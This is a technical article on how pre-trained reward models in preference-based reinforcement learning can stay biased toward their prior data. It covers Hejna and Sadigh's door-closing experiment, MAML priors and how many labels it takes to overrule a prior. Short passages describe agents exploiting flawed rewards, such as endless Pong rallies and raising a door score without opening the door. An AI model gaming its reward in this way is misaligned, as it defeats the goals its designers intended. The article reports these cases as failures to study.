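# Bias of pre-trained reward models toward their prior data

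## Learning a reward from comparisons, with and without prior data

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour according to an estimate of what people want. Engineers use reward models in reinforcement learning, where an agent (such as a robot arm, game player or chatbot) tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward. A reward model usually learns from comparisons, in which a person looks at two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Because this takes a lot of human time, researchers often train the reward model on other data first, such as older tasks or demonstrations, and hope that a few comparisons will then be enough to teach it the new task. This often works, but sometimes the reward model keeps giving its highest scores to the behaviour favoured by its earlier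 training, even though the user's comparisons favour something else.

### Why people learn rewards instead of writing them

For many tasks nobody can write down a good reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to express "clean" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula tends to produce unwanted behaviour that scores well. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) makes the same point about opening a door. Rewarding the robot only once the door is open gives it almost no guidance along the way. To reward partial progress as well, the programmer has to combine the angle of the door and the distance to the handle into a single number, and the robot may find a way to raise that number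 without opening the door.

Demonstrations are an alternative to comparisons, but people can recognise many behaviours that they can't perform. Christiano and colleagues needed only 900 comparisons and less than an hour to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which would probably be hard for a person to demonstrate.

### Segments, comparisons and the formula that links them to a reward

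A segment is a short stretch of behaviour, recorded as a sequence of states (where the joints and objects are) and actions. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds, and they took three to five seconds to judge each pair. Later work measures segments in time steps. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used segments of 50 steps for walking robots and 25 for robot arms. A comparison is a label that records which of two segments the person prefers. Most set-ups also let the person declare a tie or discard the pair.

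Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare two clips rather than score one because they found that people's comparisons were much more consistent than their scores.

To get from these choices to a reward, researchers assume that each choice depends on hidden scores. Take segment A, add up the reward model's score at every step, and call the total $R_A$. Do the same for B. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons, then gives the probability that the person prefers A:

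$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}, \qquad R_A = \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^A, a_t^A)$$

Here $\hat{r}(s,a)$ is the reward model's score for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two segments' total scores. Equal totals give each segment a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring segment a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to every step's score therefore doesn't change the prediction, as long as the two segments have the same length. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts who will win.

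Training then looks for the scores that best predict the labels, by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_{(A,B,y)} \big[\, y_A \log P(A \succ B) + y_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

If the person picked A, then $y_A = 1$ and $y_B = 0$; for a tie, both are one half. Unless there is a tie, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 88%, the loss is about 0.13 when the person picks A and about 2.13 when the person picks B. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss, which means raising $R$ for the chosen segments relative to the rejected ones.

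A label like this carries very little information. It shows which segment was preferred, but not which of the 25 or 50 steps were responsible.

### The training loop

Much of the later robot work builds on the algorithm in *PEBBLE* (2021). It starts with an exploration phase that uses no labels at all. The agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, because a robot twitching at random gives the labeller nothing worth comparing. This phase trains the policy and leaves the reward model alone, so PEBBLE still counts as learning the reward from scratch. After that, the loop goes as follows:

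1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores each step in a buffer along with the reward model's score for it.
2. At fixed intervals (every 5,000 steps for the robot arms in B-Pref), the program draws pairs of segments from the buffer and a teacher labels them. It often picks the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most, an ensemble being several reward models, usually three, trained side by side.
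3. The reward model trains on the labels collected so far, using the cross-entropy loss.
4. The program goes back through the buffer and rescores the stored steps with the updated reward model.
5. The policy trains on the rescored buffer, and the agent goes back to acting.

The fourth step rescores old experience, which PEBBLE's policy learner reuses many times to save a lot of robot time. The old scores come from earlier versions of the reward, so without rescoring, the policy would train on several versions at once. The segments in step 2 come only from things the agent has done, so the teacher can't choose a behaviour the policy never tries.

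### Scripted teachers, and what learning from scratch costs

In most of these experiments, a scripted teacher, not a person, compares the segments. This teacher is a program that adds up the task's true reward over each segment and picks the one with the larger total. The agent never sees the true reward, but the experimenters can use it to label thousands of pairs quickly and then measure exactly how well the policy performs.

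Testing with scripted labels probably makes the methods look better than they would with human labels. On simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that labels from real people ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on one task where people did better, apparently because the experimenters had asked them to favour a robot that stood upright. Lee and colleagues built scripted teachers with faults: one flips 10% of its answers, one samples its answers from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and one gives more weight to the end of the clip. PEBBLE often did poorly when the labels contained errors.

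Researchers usually test on Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, such as pressing a button, opening a drawer or sweeping a puck into a hole. *Meta-World* (2019) introduced the set, and *Meta-World+* (2025) standardised it. Researchers report the success rate, the share of attempts in which the arm completes the task.

Learning these tasks from scratch has taken a lot of labels. Christiano and colleagues used about 700 comparisons on simple simulated robots and 5,500 on Atari games. Hejna and Sadigh report that on Meta-World, PEBBLE used 25,000 comparisons for opening a drawer and up to 50,000 for the most demanding tasks. At three to five seconds per comparison, 25,000 comparisons would take one person 21 to 35 hours.

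The number of comparisons needed has since fallen. *STAR*, a 2025 algorithm by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, used no earlier tasks or demonstrations in its simulated robot-arm experiments. It was allowed 100 comparisons for pressing a button and 4,000 for sweeping the puck. Averaged over three Meta-World tasks, its policies matched one trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE with the same budgets reached 36% of that level. So prior data isn't the only way to save labels, and the savings from using it will look smaller when the baseline is STAR instead of PEBBLE.

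### Where the prior comes from

Still, most new tasks resemble old ones. Data from opening windows and drawers ought to help with a door, and it seems wasteful to throw it away. Hejna and Sadigh cut the number of comparisons by a factor of 20 on Meta-World by starting from data of this kind. Researchers have tried several sources of prior data and prior rewards:

- Comparisons from other tasks. Hejna and Sadigh trained their reward model on labelled segments from ten earlier Meta-World tasks.
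- Demonstrations. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined recordings of human play, available from the start, with comparisons that people gave during training.
- Low-quality behaviour. Muslimani and Taylor pre-train on recordings of sub-optimal behaviour that carry no reward labels.
- Hand-written or model-written rewards. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, used simple distance formulas (hand to object, object to goal) and, separately, reward code that the language model GPT-5 wrote from a description of the task.
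- Large pre-trained language and vision models. A reward model for text usually starts out as a language model, and one for robot video can start from a network trained on images and captions, so whatever the network picked up there comes along.

Pre-training on comparisons or on internet text sets the network's initial weights, which later training can change. A distance formula has no weights to train, so it has to be a separate term alongside the learned part. Either way, the new reward model starts out scoring some behaviours above others, and those scores may be wrong for the new task.

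### Over-regularisation

In statistics, regularisation means any pressure that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, and some is usually desirable. Christiano and colleagues penalised large weights in their reward model and tuned the penalty so that the loss on held-out comparisons stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on training comparisons. Pre-training can exert a similar pressure, but it pulls the model toward a particular earlier reward.

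Over-regularisation occurs when this pull is so strong that the reward model stays too close to its prior to fit the new target behaviour. The term comes from Hejna and Sadigh, who wrote that pre-training "can occasionally over-regularize the learned reward model" and pointed to their experiment with a simulated door.

Suppose a robot has learned to close doors by gripping the handle and swinging them shut. Its new user prefers that it shove the door with the side of its arm, which is faster, so she picks the shove whenever she compares two clips. An over-regularised reward model will still give the higher score to using the handle, and the policy trained on those scores will keep doing so. This does little harm here because the door still closes, but if the handle were broken, the robot would be unable to close the door.

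Overfitting to a small number of labels can look the same to the user, because the robot again fails to do what she wants, but the cause is nearly the opposite. Say she has labelled ten pairs, and in almost all of them the shove happened to come from the left. A reward model trained from scratch on those labels may end up rewarding any movement from the left, whether or not a door is involved. Bai and colleagues trace overfitting to the loss. With a clear label, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap $R_A - R_B$ grows, so no finite gap minimises it, and the model becomes overconfident about the few pairs in its training data. They regularise more by softening each label by a small amount $\varepsilon$, which makes the best gap finite, at $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ (about 2.2 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1). This would be the wrong remedy for the robot that won't let go of the handle,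 because it weakens labels that already have too little influence on the reward model.

A rough way to tell the two apart is to train a second reward model from scratch on the same comparisons. If it learns to score the shove highly and the pre-trained one doesn't, the prior is probably the cause. Hejna and Sadigh would expect this result when the new task is far from the earlier ones. If neither model learns it, the labels were probably too few or too noisy. Forgetting is a different problem, in which the reward model learns to score the shove highly but loses what it had learned about handles.

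A separate problem arises when a policy exploits a flawed reward. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The reward model had learned that losing a point is bad but not that winning one is good, and in some runs the agent learned to keep the ball in play in endless rallies. Nobody had asked for that behaviour, whereas the robot at the handle is doing what an earlier teacher wanted. The two problems can overlap, because a reward model stuck near its prior is also flawed, and a policy may well exploit its errors. But a robot that grips the handle and shuts the door looks competent, which probably makes over-regularisation harder to spot than endless rallies in Pong.

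## The Door Close experiment and meta-learned reward models

Pre-training mostly worked very well in the study that named over-regularisation. Hejna and Sadigh, two researchers at Stanford, wanted to reduce the number of comparisons enough for a real person to supply them all, and they succeeded on most tasks. But when a person labelled the comparisons for closing a door, the method without pre-training came fairly close to matching theirs.

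### Weights that adapt in a few steps

A reward model pre-trained on ten old tasks in the obvious way, by finding one set of weights that best predicts the labels on all ten, may be a poor starting point for learning an eleventh. Tasks conflict, so training on all of them at once produces a compromise. For example, a clip of a door swinging shut should score well if the task is to close the door and badly if the task is to open it.

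Hejna and Sadigh used meta-learning instead, which trains a model so that it will learn new tasks quickly. Their algorithm was model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. Write $\psi$ for the reward model's weights, $D_i$ for the comparisons from old task $i$, and $L$ for the cross-entropy loss. The inner update takes one step of gradient descent on a single task, which produces temporary weights for that task:

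$$\psi_i' = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i)$$

The outer update then changes the starting weights $\psi$ so that the temporary weights do better:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_{i} L(\psi_i', D_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The program uses 32 comparisons for the inner step and another 32 for the outer step, so the outer loss measures whether the inner step helped on comparisons it didn't use. The outer loss depends only on the weights after the inner step, not on how well $\psi$ itself predicts the labels.

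A model with a single weight shows the difference this makes. Suppose the best weight is 0 for task A and 10 for task B. The loss is half the squared distance from the best weight, multiplied by 9 for task B to make it steeper. Ordinary pre-training minimises the total loss and ends at 9. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one gradient step from there reaches 9.9 for task B but only 8.1 for task A, which is still far from 0. MAML ends at 1. One step from 1 reaches 0.9 for task A and 9.1 for task B, so both end up close to their best weights. MAML can start far from task B's best weight because B's loss is steep enough for one step to cover most of the distance.

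Meta-learning trains the weights to adapt to the training tasks in a few steps. This doesn't ensure that a few steps will be enough for a task unlike any of them, and a few small steps can't move the weights very far from where they started.

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) used MAML to learn rewards from demonstrations before Hejna and Sadigh did, in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They built simulated houses in which an agent had to find an object and sometimes carry it to another room, and they gave each reward model five demonstrations of a new task. In houses the agent knew from training, it succeeded 77.3% of the time with the MAML-trained model and 65.4% with a model trained from scratch. With ordinary pre-training on the same old tasks, it succeeded only 60.8% of the time. Researchers call this negative transfer, when pre-training gives worse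 results than training from scratch. Before the MAML-trained model saw any demonstrations of the new task, the success rate was just 20.7%, so its starting weights, like the weight of 1 in the example, were useful mainly as a starting point for further training.

### Starting over after every feedback session

PEBBLE keeps training the same reward model as new labels come in. Hejna and Sadigh's program starts again from the pre-trained weights each time:

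1. The teacher compares a small batch of pairs (8 to 20 on the Meta-World tasks). After the first batch, the program picks pairs by ensemble disagreement.
2. The program discards the reward model's current weights and restores the pre-trained ones.
3. It adapts those weights to every label collected so far, taking up to 40 gradient steps and stopping once the model predicts 95% of the labels correctly.
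4. If 40 steps aren't enough, the program trains the model further with Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm.
5. The policy continues training on the new scores until the next session.

With a budget of 200 comparisons and 8 per session, Hejna and Sadigh reset the reward model to its MAML initialization 25 times. They do this because the reward that best fits the labels changes as more labels arrive, and they want each adaptation to start from that initialization and use all the labels collected so far.

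### Ten old tasks and six new ones

The old data came from ten Meta-World tasks. Each task had 25 variants, with the objects and their goals in different places, and each variant had 6,000 comparisons, for a total of 1.5 million. The comparisons used recordings of both good and bad behaviour: noisy runs by a policy written for the same variant, runs by policies for other variants and tasks, and a few runs of random movement. A scripted teacher labelled all the comparisons.

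The researchers then tested the method on six tasks that the reward model hadn't seen: closing a window, closing a door, unlocking a door, pressing a button, opening a drawer and sweeping a puck into a hole. They allowed 200 new comparisons for closing the window or the door and up to 2,500 for sweeping, a twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budgets. A scripted teacher gave these labels too, and they ran each method five times per task.

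On every task except pressing the button, the method ended up as successful as a policy trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned no useful policy from the same number of labels. On three of the tasks, halving the number of labels again barely changed the pre-trained method's performance.

The twentyfold saving doesn't count the 1.5 million comparisons from old tasks. People didn't have to label those because the simulator contains a true reward for every old task. Where nobody has written such a reward, Hejna and Sadigh suggest using policies for the old tasks, if they exist. A program could label each policy's behaviour as better at its own task than the other policies' behaviour. That seems workable, though they didn't test it.

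To see whether the resets mattered, they added a baseline called Init, which starts from the same pre-trained weights but never goes back to them and trains with Adam throughout, as PEBBLE does. Init generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method, so the old data helped even without resets, and the way the model adapted to new labels helped further. The comparison doesn't show how much of the second gain came from the resets, because Init also uses Adam instead of MAML's gradient steps. The gap between Init and the full method was small on a task where a simulated robot had to run at a particular speed.

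Hejna and Sadigh also tried their policies on a real Franka Panda robot arm. It had to move its hand to a goal, or push a block to one, and only the learned reward specified where the goal was. The training took place in simulation with scripted labels, 200 for reaching and 2,000 for pushing. Hejna and Sadigh report how far from the goal the hand or block ended up on average:

| Task | Pre-trained reward model | PEBBLE |
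|---|---|---|
| Reach, goal 1 | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reach, goal 2 | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Push block, goal 1 | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Push block, goal 2 | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

The pre-trained model was closer every time, but none of these averages met the study's definition of success, which was getting within 2.5 cm when reaching and 5 cm when pushing. The block results also come from only two training runs per goal, and for the first goal the variation in distance was almost as large as the average.

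### Closing a window and a door with human labels

For the runs with human labels, Hejna and Sadigh changed the procedure slightly. People often see no difference within the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees, so on the Meta-World tasks the program drew half of all pairs at random. The user could skip a pair, but a skip still counted against the budget. The policy also trained for twice as long between sessions.

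A single user, an expert already familiar with preference-based learning and the simulator, supplied all the labels for the window and door tasks. For each task, this user trained four policies in parallel, two with each method. The window task had a budget of 64 comparisons and took about 45 minutes, and the door task had a budget of 100 and took about an hour.

PEBBLE failed completely on the window but made what the researchers called "non-trivial progress" on the door. *Sample-Efficient Training for Robots*, a summary of the study from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the pre-trained method succeeded 100% of the time on the window and PEBBLE 10%. On the door, the figures were 95% and 75%. The pre-trained reward model therefore did better on both tasks, but PEBBLE did surprisingly well on the door without any old data.

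Hejna and Sadigh explain that a robot can close the door by slamming its arm into it, but their reward prior encourages the robot to grasp the handle first, which takes longer and is presumably harder to learn. The two policies they describe on their project page fit this account. The pre-trained method's robot goes to the handle and closes the door from there, while PEBBLE's slams into the corner of the door.

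The remark about over-regularising appears in a list of the method's limitations, without an exact explanation. It probably means that the prior kept the robot using the handle when a shove would have been enough. But the project page also says that the handle policy was closer to what the user wanted. If so, the prior pushed the robot toward the right behaviour, unlike in the earlier example, where the user preferred the shove and kept getting the handle. That makes the real door an odd example of over-regularising.

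The prior also seems to have made labeling easier for the user. On the window and door tasks, the user skipped fewer pairs and made fewer mistakes with the pre-trained method, probably because the prior got the robot to touch objects early. Midway through the door task, one pair from the pre-trained method showed a fully closed door next to an open one, while a PEBBLE pair from the same stage showed a door that was at most partly closed. Some of the pre-trained method's lead may therefore come from better labels rather than a better starting reward.

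### Whether the prior was to blame

The evidence for over-regularisation here is limited because it comes from one user and two runs per method. PEBBLE's reported 75% average could come from one run at 100% and another at 50%, and a third run could have changed the conclusion. The researchers describe their explanation only as "likely".

Their explanation for PEBBLE's success also doesn't require a flawed prior. If slamming is easy to learn, a method without prior data will do fairly well on the door and badly on the window, regardless of how a pre-trained model does. The prior is at fault only if it made the pre-trained method perform worse than it otherwise would have. The only sign of this is that 5% of attempts failed, and the same method matched a policy trained on the true reward when it had scripted labels and twice the budget.

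The study has no control that isolates the prior. PEBBLE differs from the full method in its starting weights, resets and training algorithm. The user didn't train any policies with Init, which would at least have separated the starting weights from the rest. A better control would be a second reward model, pre-trained on old tasks that involve no handles and then adapted to the same 100 comparisons. If that model learned to score the slam highly and the original didn't, the handle data would be the likely cause. An even easier check would be to take a few clips of each way of closing the door and compare how the reward model scores them before and after it adapts.

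The training procedure gives another reason for doubt. The program switches to Adam if the model is still below 95% accuracy after 40 small steps, which alone might well leave it too close to its prior to fit the user's labels. Assuming this worked, the final reward model agreed with nearly all of the labels, so the prior can't have overridden many of them. The prior could still have determined how the model ranked slamming the door against closing it carefully if the labels hardly ever compared the two. That is quite possible, since the pairs come from the robot's own behaviour and this robot kept going to the handle.

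### Tasks far from the old ones

Hejna and Sadigh's prediction that training from scratch wins on tasks far from the old ones is easier to test.

Something similar happens to policies. *Reset & Distill* (2024) studies agents that learn Meta-World tasks one after another, and argues that learning one task can make the next one hard to learn, even when the agent would have learned it easily from scratch. This finding may not carry over to reward models, for which the results are mixed.

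Xu and colleagues reported relevant results before anyone made the prediction. In houses the agent had never seen, their MAML-trained reward model beat training from scratch by 82.6% to 76.5%. In a separate navigation game with unfamiliar objects, it did better when there were few demonstrations, but training from scratch caught up at around 20. These tasks weren't very different from the training tasks, though, since the agent was still finding and carrying things, just in a new house.

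In a student project, *Comparison of Various Meta-Learning Paradigms in Few-Shot Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kapnadak, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the pre-training and adapted the reward model to four new Meta-World tasks, including opening a drawer and pulling a lever. The model learned to predict the labels well in far fewer passes over the data than pre-training had taken. The students didn't train any policies on the adapted rewards or compare them with rewards learned from scratch, so the project confirms that adaptation is quick but doesn't test the prediction.

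In a more recent test, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, ran the method as a baseline with three old tasks and 100 human labels for each, plus another 100 for the new task. It did poorly on everything. They blame the shortage of old data, and say that the original method assumed roughly 10,000 labels across its ten tasks. Hejna and Sadigh's appendix gives 1.5 million, about 5,000 times as many as *PrefO2O* used for its old tasks. The failure is therefore strong evidence that MAML needs a lot of data, but very weak evidence about the effect of distance between tasks.

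Wang and colleagues' own method is more informative on that point. It matches pairs of segments from the new task to similar pairs from the old ones and copies the old labels across, so it needs no human labels on the new task. When the old comparisons came from a different simulated robot set-up, its success rate fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points. They report that it still did about as well as, or better than, reward models trained from scratch on labels from the true reward. That counts against a general rule that training from scratch works better once the old data is different enough. It doesn't refute Hejna and Sadigh's prediction, which was about adapting a pre-trained model's weights. The test was also limited to tasks in which a robot arm moves objects. None of these studies gives pre-trained and from-scratch reward models the same new labels while making the new task progressively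 less like the old ones, which would be needed to settle the question.

Other researchers leave the pre-trained weights unchanged. In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) draw a pool of candidate tasks from what the system learned in pre-training and pick the one that contradicts the fewest of the user's answers. Presumably, the user can't get the behaviour they want if it isn't in the pool. Cao and colleagues keep the prior reward fixed and learn a correction to add to it. They report that this works even when the prior's meaning is reversed.

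## How many comparisons it takes to overrule a prior

We can use Bayesian statistics to estimate how many labels a user must give before a reward model stops favouring its old behaviour. The prior gives each possible reward a probability before any new labels arrive. Multiplying that probability by how well the reward predicts the user's labels gives the posterior. Most neural reward models don't calculate this explicitly, but training one briefly from pre-trained weights can have a similar effect.

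### The most probable reward

Write $r_0$ for the old reward and $r$ for any candidate. A simple choice of prior is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with its centre at the old reward:

$$P(r) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert r - r_0 \rVert^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

The standard deviation $s$ sets how far the new reward is likely to lie from the old one. If $D$ stands for the user's labels, Bayes' rule says that $P(r \mid D)$ is proportional to $P(D \mid r)\,P(r)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $P(D \mid r)$ is the product of the probabilities that $r$ gives to her choices, and the negative logarithm of that product is the cross-entropy loss $L(r)$. Taking negative logarithms of the whole expression gives:

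$$-\log P(r \mid D) = L(r) + \frac{\lVert r - r_0 \rVert^2}{2s^2} + \text{constant}$$

The most probable reward minimizes this sum. Each new label adds a term to $L$, while the penalty for moving away from $r_0$ stays the same, so enough consistent labels will outweigh any Gaussian prior. The number needed depends mostly on $s$. Cao and colleagues derive their residual method from the same objective, but in practice they replace the squared penalty with a hard cap on the size of the correction.

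### A prior that is two points out

Take the user who wants the robot to shove the door. Suppose the prior scores a shove 2 points below using the handle, which means that it gives her only a 12% chance of picking the shove. Let $d$ be the shove's total score minus the handle's, and let $s$ be the prior's standard deviation for that gap. She compares the two behaviours $n$ times and picks the shove every time. The most probable $d$ then minimises

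$$n \log(1 + e^{-d}) + \frac{(d+2)^2}{2s^2}$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{n}{1+e^{d}} = \frac{d+2}{s^2}$$

The ranking flips at $d = 0$, where the equation becomes $n/2 = 2/s^2$, so $n = 4/s^2$. If she picks the shove in only a share $q$ of the comparisons, the condition is $n(q - \tfrac{1}{2}) = 2/s^2$, so picking it 75% of the time doubles the number of labels needed. The table gives the number of labels at which the two behaviours tie. One more vote for the shove then puts it ahead.

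| Standard deviation $s$ | Prior chance that the shove is better | All labels for the shove | 90% for the shove | 75% for the shove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3 in 100,000 | 16 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.2 | under 1 in 10²² | 100 | 125 | 200 |

A few labelling mistakes add surprisingly little to the number of labels she needs, but near-ties add much more. If she picks the shove only 55% of the time, she needs ten times as many labels as if she always picked it.

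The prior's confidence matters more than the size of its error. Doubling the gap from 2 points to 4 doubles the number of labels needed, but halving $s$ quadruples it. A reward model with a large error may therefore be easier to correct than one with a small error if its confidence is much lower.

Raising the shove's reward to match the handle's may not be enough in practice, because a policy can easily fail to learn from a tiny difference in reward. Reversing the prior, so that the shove is 2 points ahead instead of 2 points behind, takes about $34/s^2$ unanimous labels, more than eight times as many as reaching a tie. These counts include only comparisons between a shove and the handle. The user in the door experiment was limited to 100 comparisons. With $s = 0.2$, reaching a tie would have taken all of them, even if every pair had shown one shove and one use of the handle.

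*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses a Beta distribution, rather than a Gaussian, over the chance that a trajectory (a complete recording of one attempt) beats an average one. Its two parameters act like counts of votes already cast, one for wins and the other for losses. A prior worth 12 votes for the shove and 88 for the handle needs 76 unanimous labels for the shove to reach a tie. A prior that also gives the shove 12% but is worth only 10 votes needs 8.

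They added the votes for a different reason. In a fixed set of recordings, people may have compared some trajectories only once or twice. The extra votes stop those trajectories' scores from growing without limit, much as softened labels do. So a prior that delays a reward model from scoring a new behaviour highly also keeps one label from changing its scores too much.

Researchers don't usually choose $s$ or count the votes for a neural reward model, though some have measured label counts directly in language reward models. The prior's strength depends partly on how long the model trains.

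### Stopping early acts as a hidden prior

A network that takes only a few gradient steps from its pre-trained weights will end up near them, even if its loss contains no penalty for moving away. The effect is easiest to calculate for a quadratic loss, which rises with the square of the distance from the best weight. Call the step size $\alpha$ and the curvature $\lambda$, which measures how steeply the loss rises. Each step multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \alpha\lambda$, so after $k$ steps:

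$$\text{share of the initial error left} = (1 - \alpha\lambda)^k$$

After 100 steps, 37% of the error remains if $\alpha\lambda$ is 0.01, and 90% remains if it is 0.001. Hejna and Sadigh's program takes up to 40 steps before it switches to Adam. After 40 steps, 67% and 96% of the error would remain, respectively.

The curvature of the loss differs between combinations of a network's weights. It is high for combinations the labels carry a lot of information about and low for those they carry little about. If nearly every labelled pair shows the robot using the handle, the weights that determine the score for shoving barely affect the loss, so they stay about where pre-training left them. If the labels carry no information about a combination, its curvature is zero and no amount of training on those labels changes it.

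Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, use an older result to show that this is more than an analogy. For linear regression with squared error, $k$ gradient steps lead to exactly the weights that are most probable under a Gaussian prior with its centre at the starting weights. For a single weight, the variance of that prior is

$$v = \frac{(1-\alpha\lambda)^{-k} - 1}{\lambda}$$

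When the labels constrain the weight only weakly, this is close to $\alpha k$, the step size times the number of steps. Cutting training from 400 steps to 100 therefore reduces the hidden variance to about a quarter. The number of labels needed in the door example grows with $1/s^2$, so the user would need about four times as many, even if the engineer shortened training only to save time.

The resemblance to a real prior can also fail because training programs usually average the loss over the labels instead of adding it up, so extra labels don't make the gradient larger. Suppose a program trains the gap $d$ directly on an averaged loss, in small steps, starting from −2. Even if the user always picks the shove, the handle stays ahead until $\alpha k$ reaches about 2.9, whether there are ten labels or ten thousand. Enough labels would overrule an explicit Gaussian prior. Here, more labels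 help only if they lead to more training steps, as they do when the program makes a fixed number of passes through the data.

Other work has extended the exact result, though mostly within linear models. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves a version for step sizes that change during training. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) proves one for a sequence of tasks in which training on each task starts from the previous task's weights, which is closer to how a pre-trained reward model learns something new. Xu and colleagues, who tested MAML in simulated houses, apply the argument to reward functions and describe the limit on gradient steps as a "locality" prior. They note that the argument is only approximate when the loss isn't quadratic, as is the case with cross-entropy.

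Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, doubt that the interpretation carries over to neural networks at all. They argue that fixing the number of steps in advance only limits which weights training can reach, a range that may exclude the right ones, and does not weigh the loss against the distance from the starting point.

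Well and colleagues tested this on a network that two other researchers had trained with MAML to learn artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a rule. The original procedure made 6 to 15 passes through the examples of each new language. Well and colleagues made 55 and found overfitting in all 56 languages, most clearly where the test contained many strings that the network hadn't seen. A learner with a real prior would normally have resisted overfitting however long it trained.

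This is good evidence that the hidden prior in a neural network depends on training being short. Longer training should therefore reduce over-regularisation by weakening the old reward's influence on the model, but it risks overfitting a small set of labels.

### When no number of labels is enough

A Gaussian prior gives every reward a nonzero probability, so enough labels can always overrule it. But Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the evidence, so a reward that starts with zero probability stays there. A hard cap on the size of a correction rules out rewards in this way, and so does a missing feature, which is a property of behaviour that matters to the user but that the reward model can't compute from its inputs.

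Suppose the user wants the robot to close the door quietly, but the reward model receives only the positions of the arm and the door, so it can't represent a reward that depends directly on noise. It might learn to favour slow movements, which would usually work but would fail on a door that squeaks when it moves slowly. Another thousand comparisons wouldn't solve this, but adding a microphone might.

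A missing feature can look like a strong prior, because in both cases the robot doesn't do what the user keeps asking for. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to detect a missing feature. Most Bayesian methods infer which of the available rewards best explains a person's behaviour. This one also estimates how well each reward explains it, using a number $\beta$ that multiplies the reward in the formula for the person's choices. A $\beta$ of zero means the behaviour is random with respect to that reward, and a large $\beta$ means it is close to optimal. The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over rewards and $\beta$. If $\beta$ is low for every reward, none of them explains what the person is doing, and the robot can ask for help or ignore the input.

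To test this, 12 people guided a real robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent only three features: how efficiently it moved, how close the cup was to the table, and how close the cup was to the laptop.

When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right reward with high confidence. They then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. As they had hoped, the robot spread its probability almost evenly over all the rewards at the lowest values of $\beta$.

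The method did worse in a repeat of the second test from a different starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded from those paths, with high confidence, that people cared about the laptop. The slow, quiet door has the same problem. If an available feature happens to vary with the missing one, the robot can find an explanation that fits well but is wrong.

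People who wanted the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the best path under the robot's formula dropped it straight to table height and kept it there. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt and left the robot unsure what the person wanted, but all 12 together were enough to identify the right reward.

Bobu and colleagues also built a faster version for physical corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving. It assumes a Gaussian prior with its centre at the robot's current reward weights, and the resulting update is

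$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, p\, \Delta\Phi$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current weights, $\Delta\Phi$ is how much the push changed the features and $p$ is the probability that the robot's features can explain the push. The step size $\alpha$ is the variance of the prior, just as in the argument about early stopping. If $p$ is close to zero, the robot keeps its old weights.

In a study with 12 participants, this version and the standard one, which always sets $p$ to 1, did about equally well when people corrected something the robot could represent. When people corrected the angle of the cup, which the robot couldn't represent in those trials, the standard version wrongly changed its other weights. The new version ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour, and participants reported fewer unwanted changes. The new version still couldn't learn to hold the cup upright, because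 it had no feature for the cup's angle.

Nobody in these experiments gave comparisons, but the researchers expect the principle to apply to them too. The equivalent warning sign would be a set of labels that look random under every reward the model can represent, although careless labels would look the same. A large neural network would also be harder to check than a model with three features, because it can fit almost any small set of labels. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and say that the robot would need much more input, enough that no single reward could explain all of it.

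### Demonstrations as the prior

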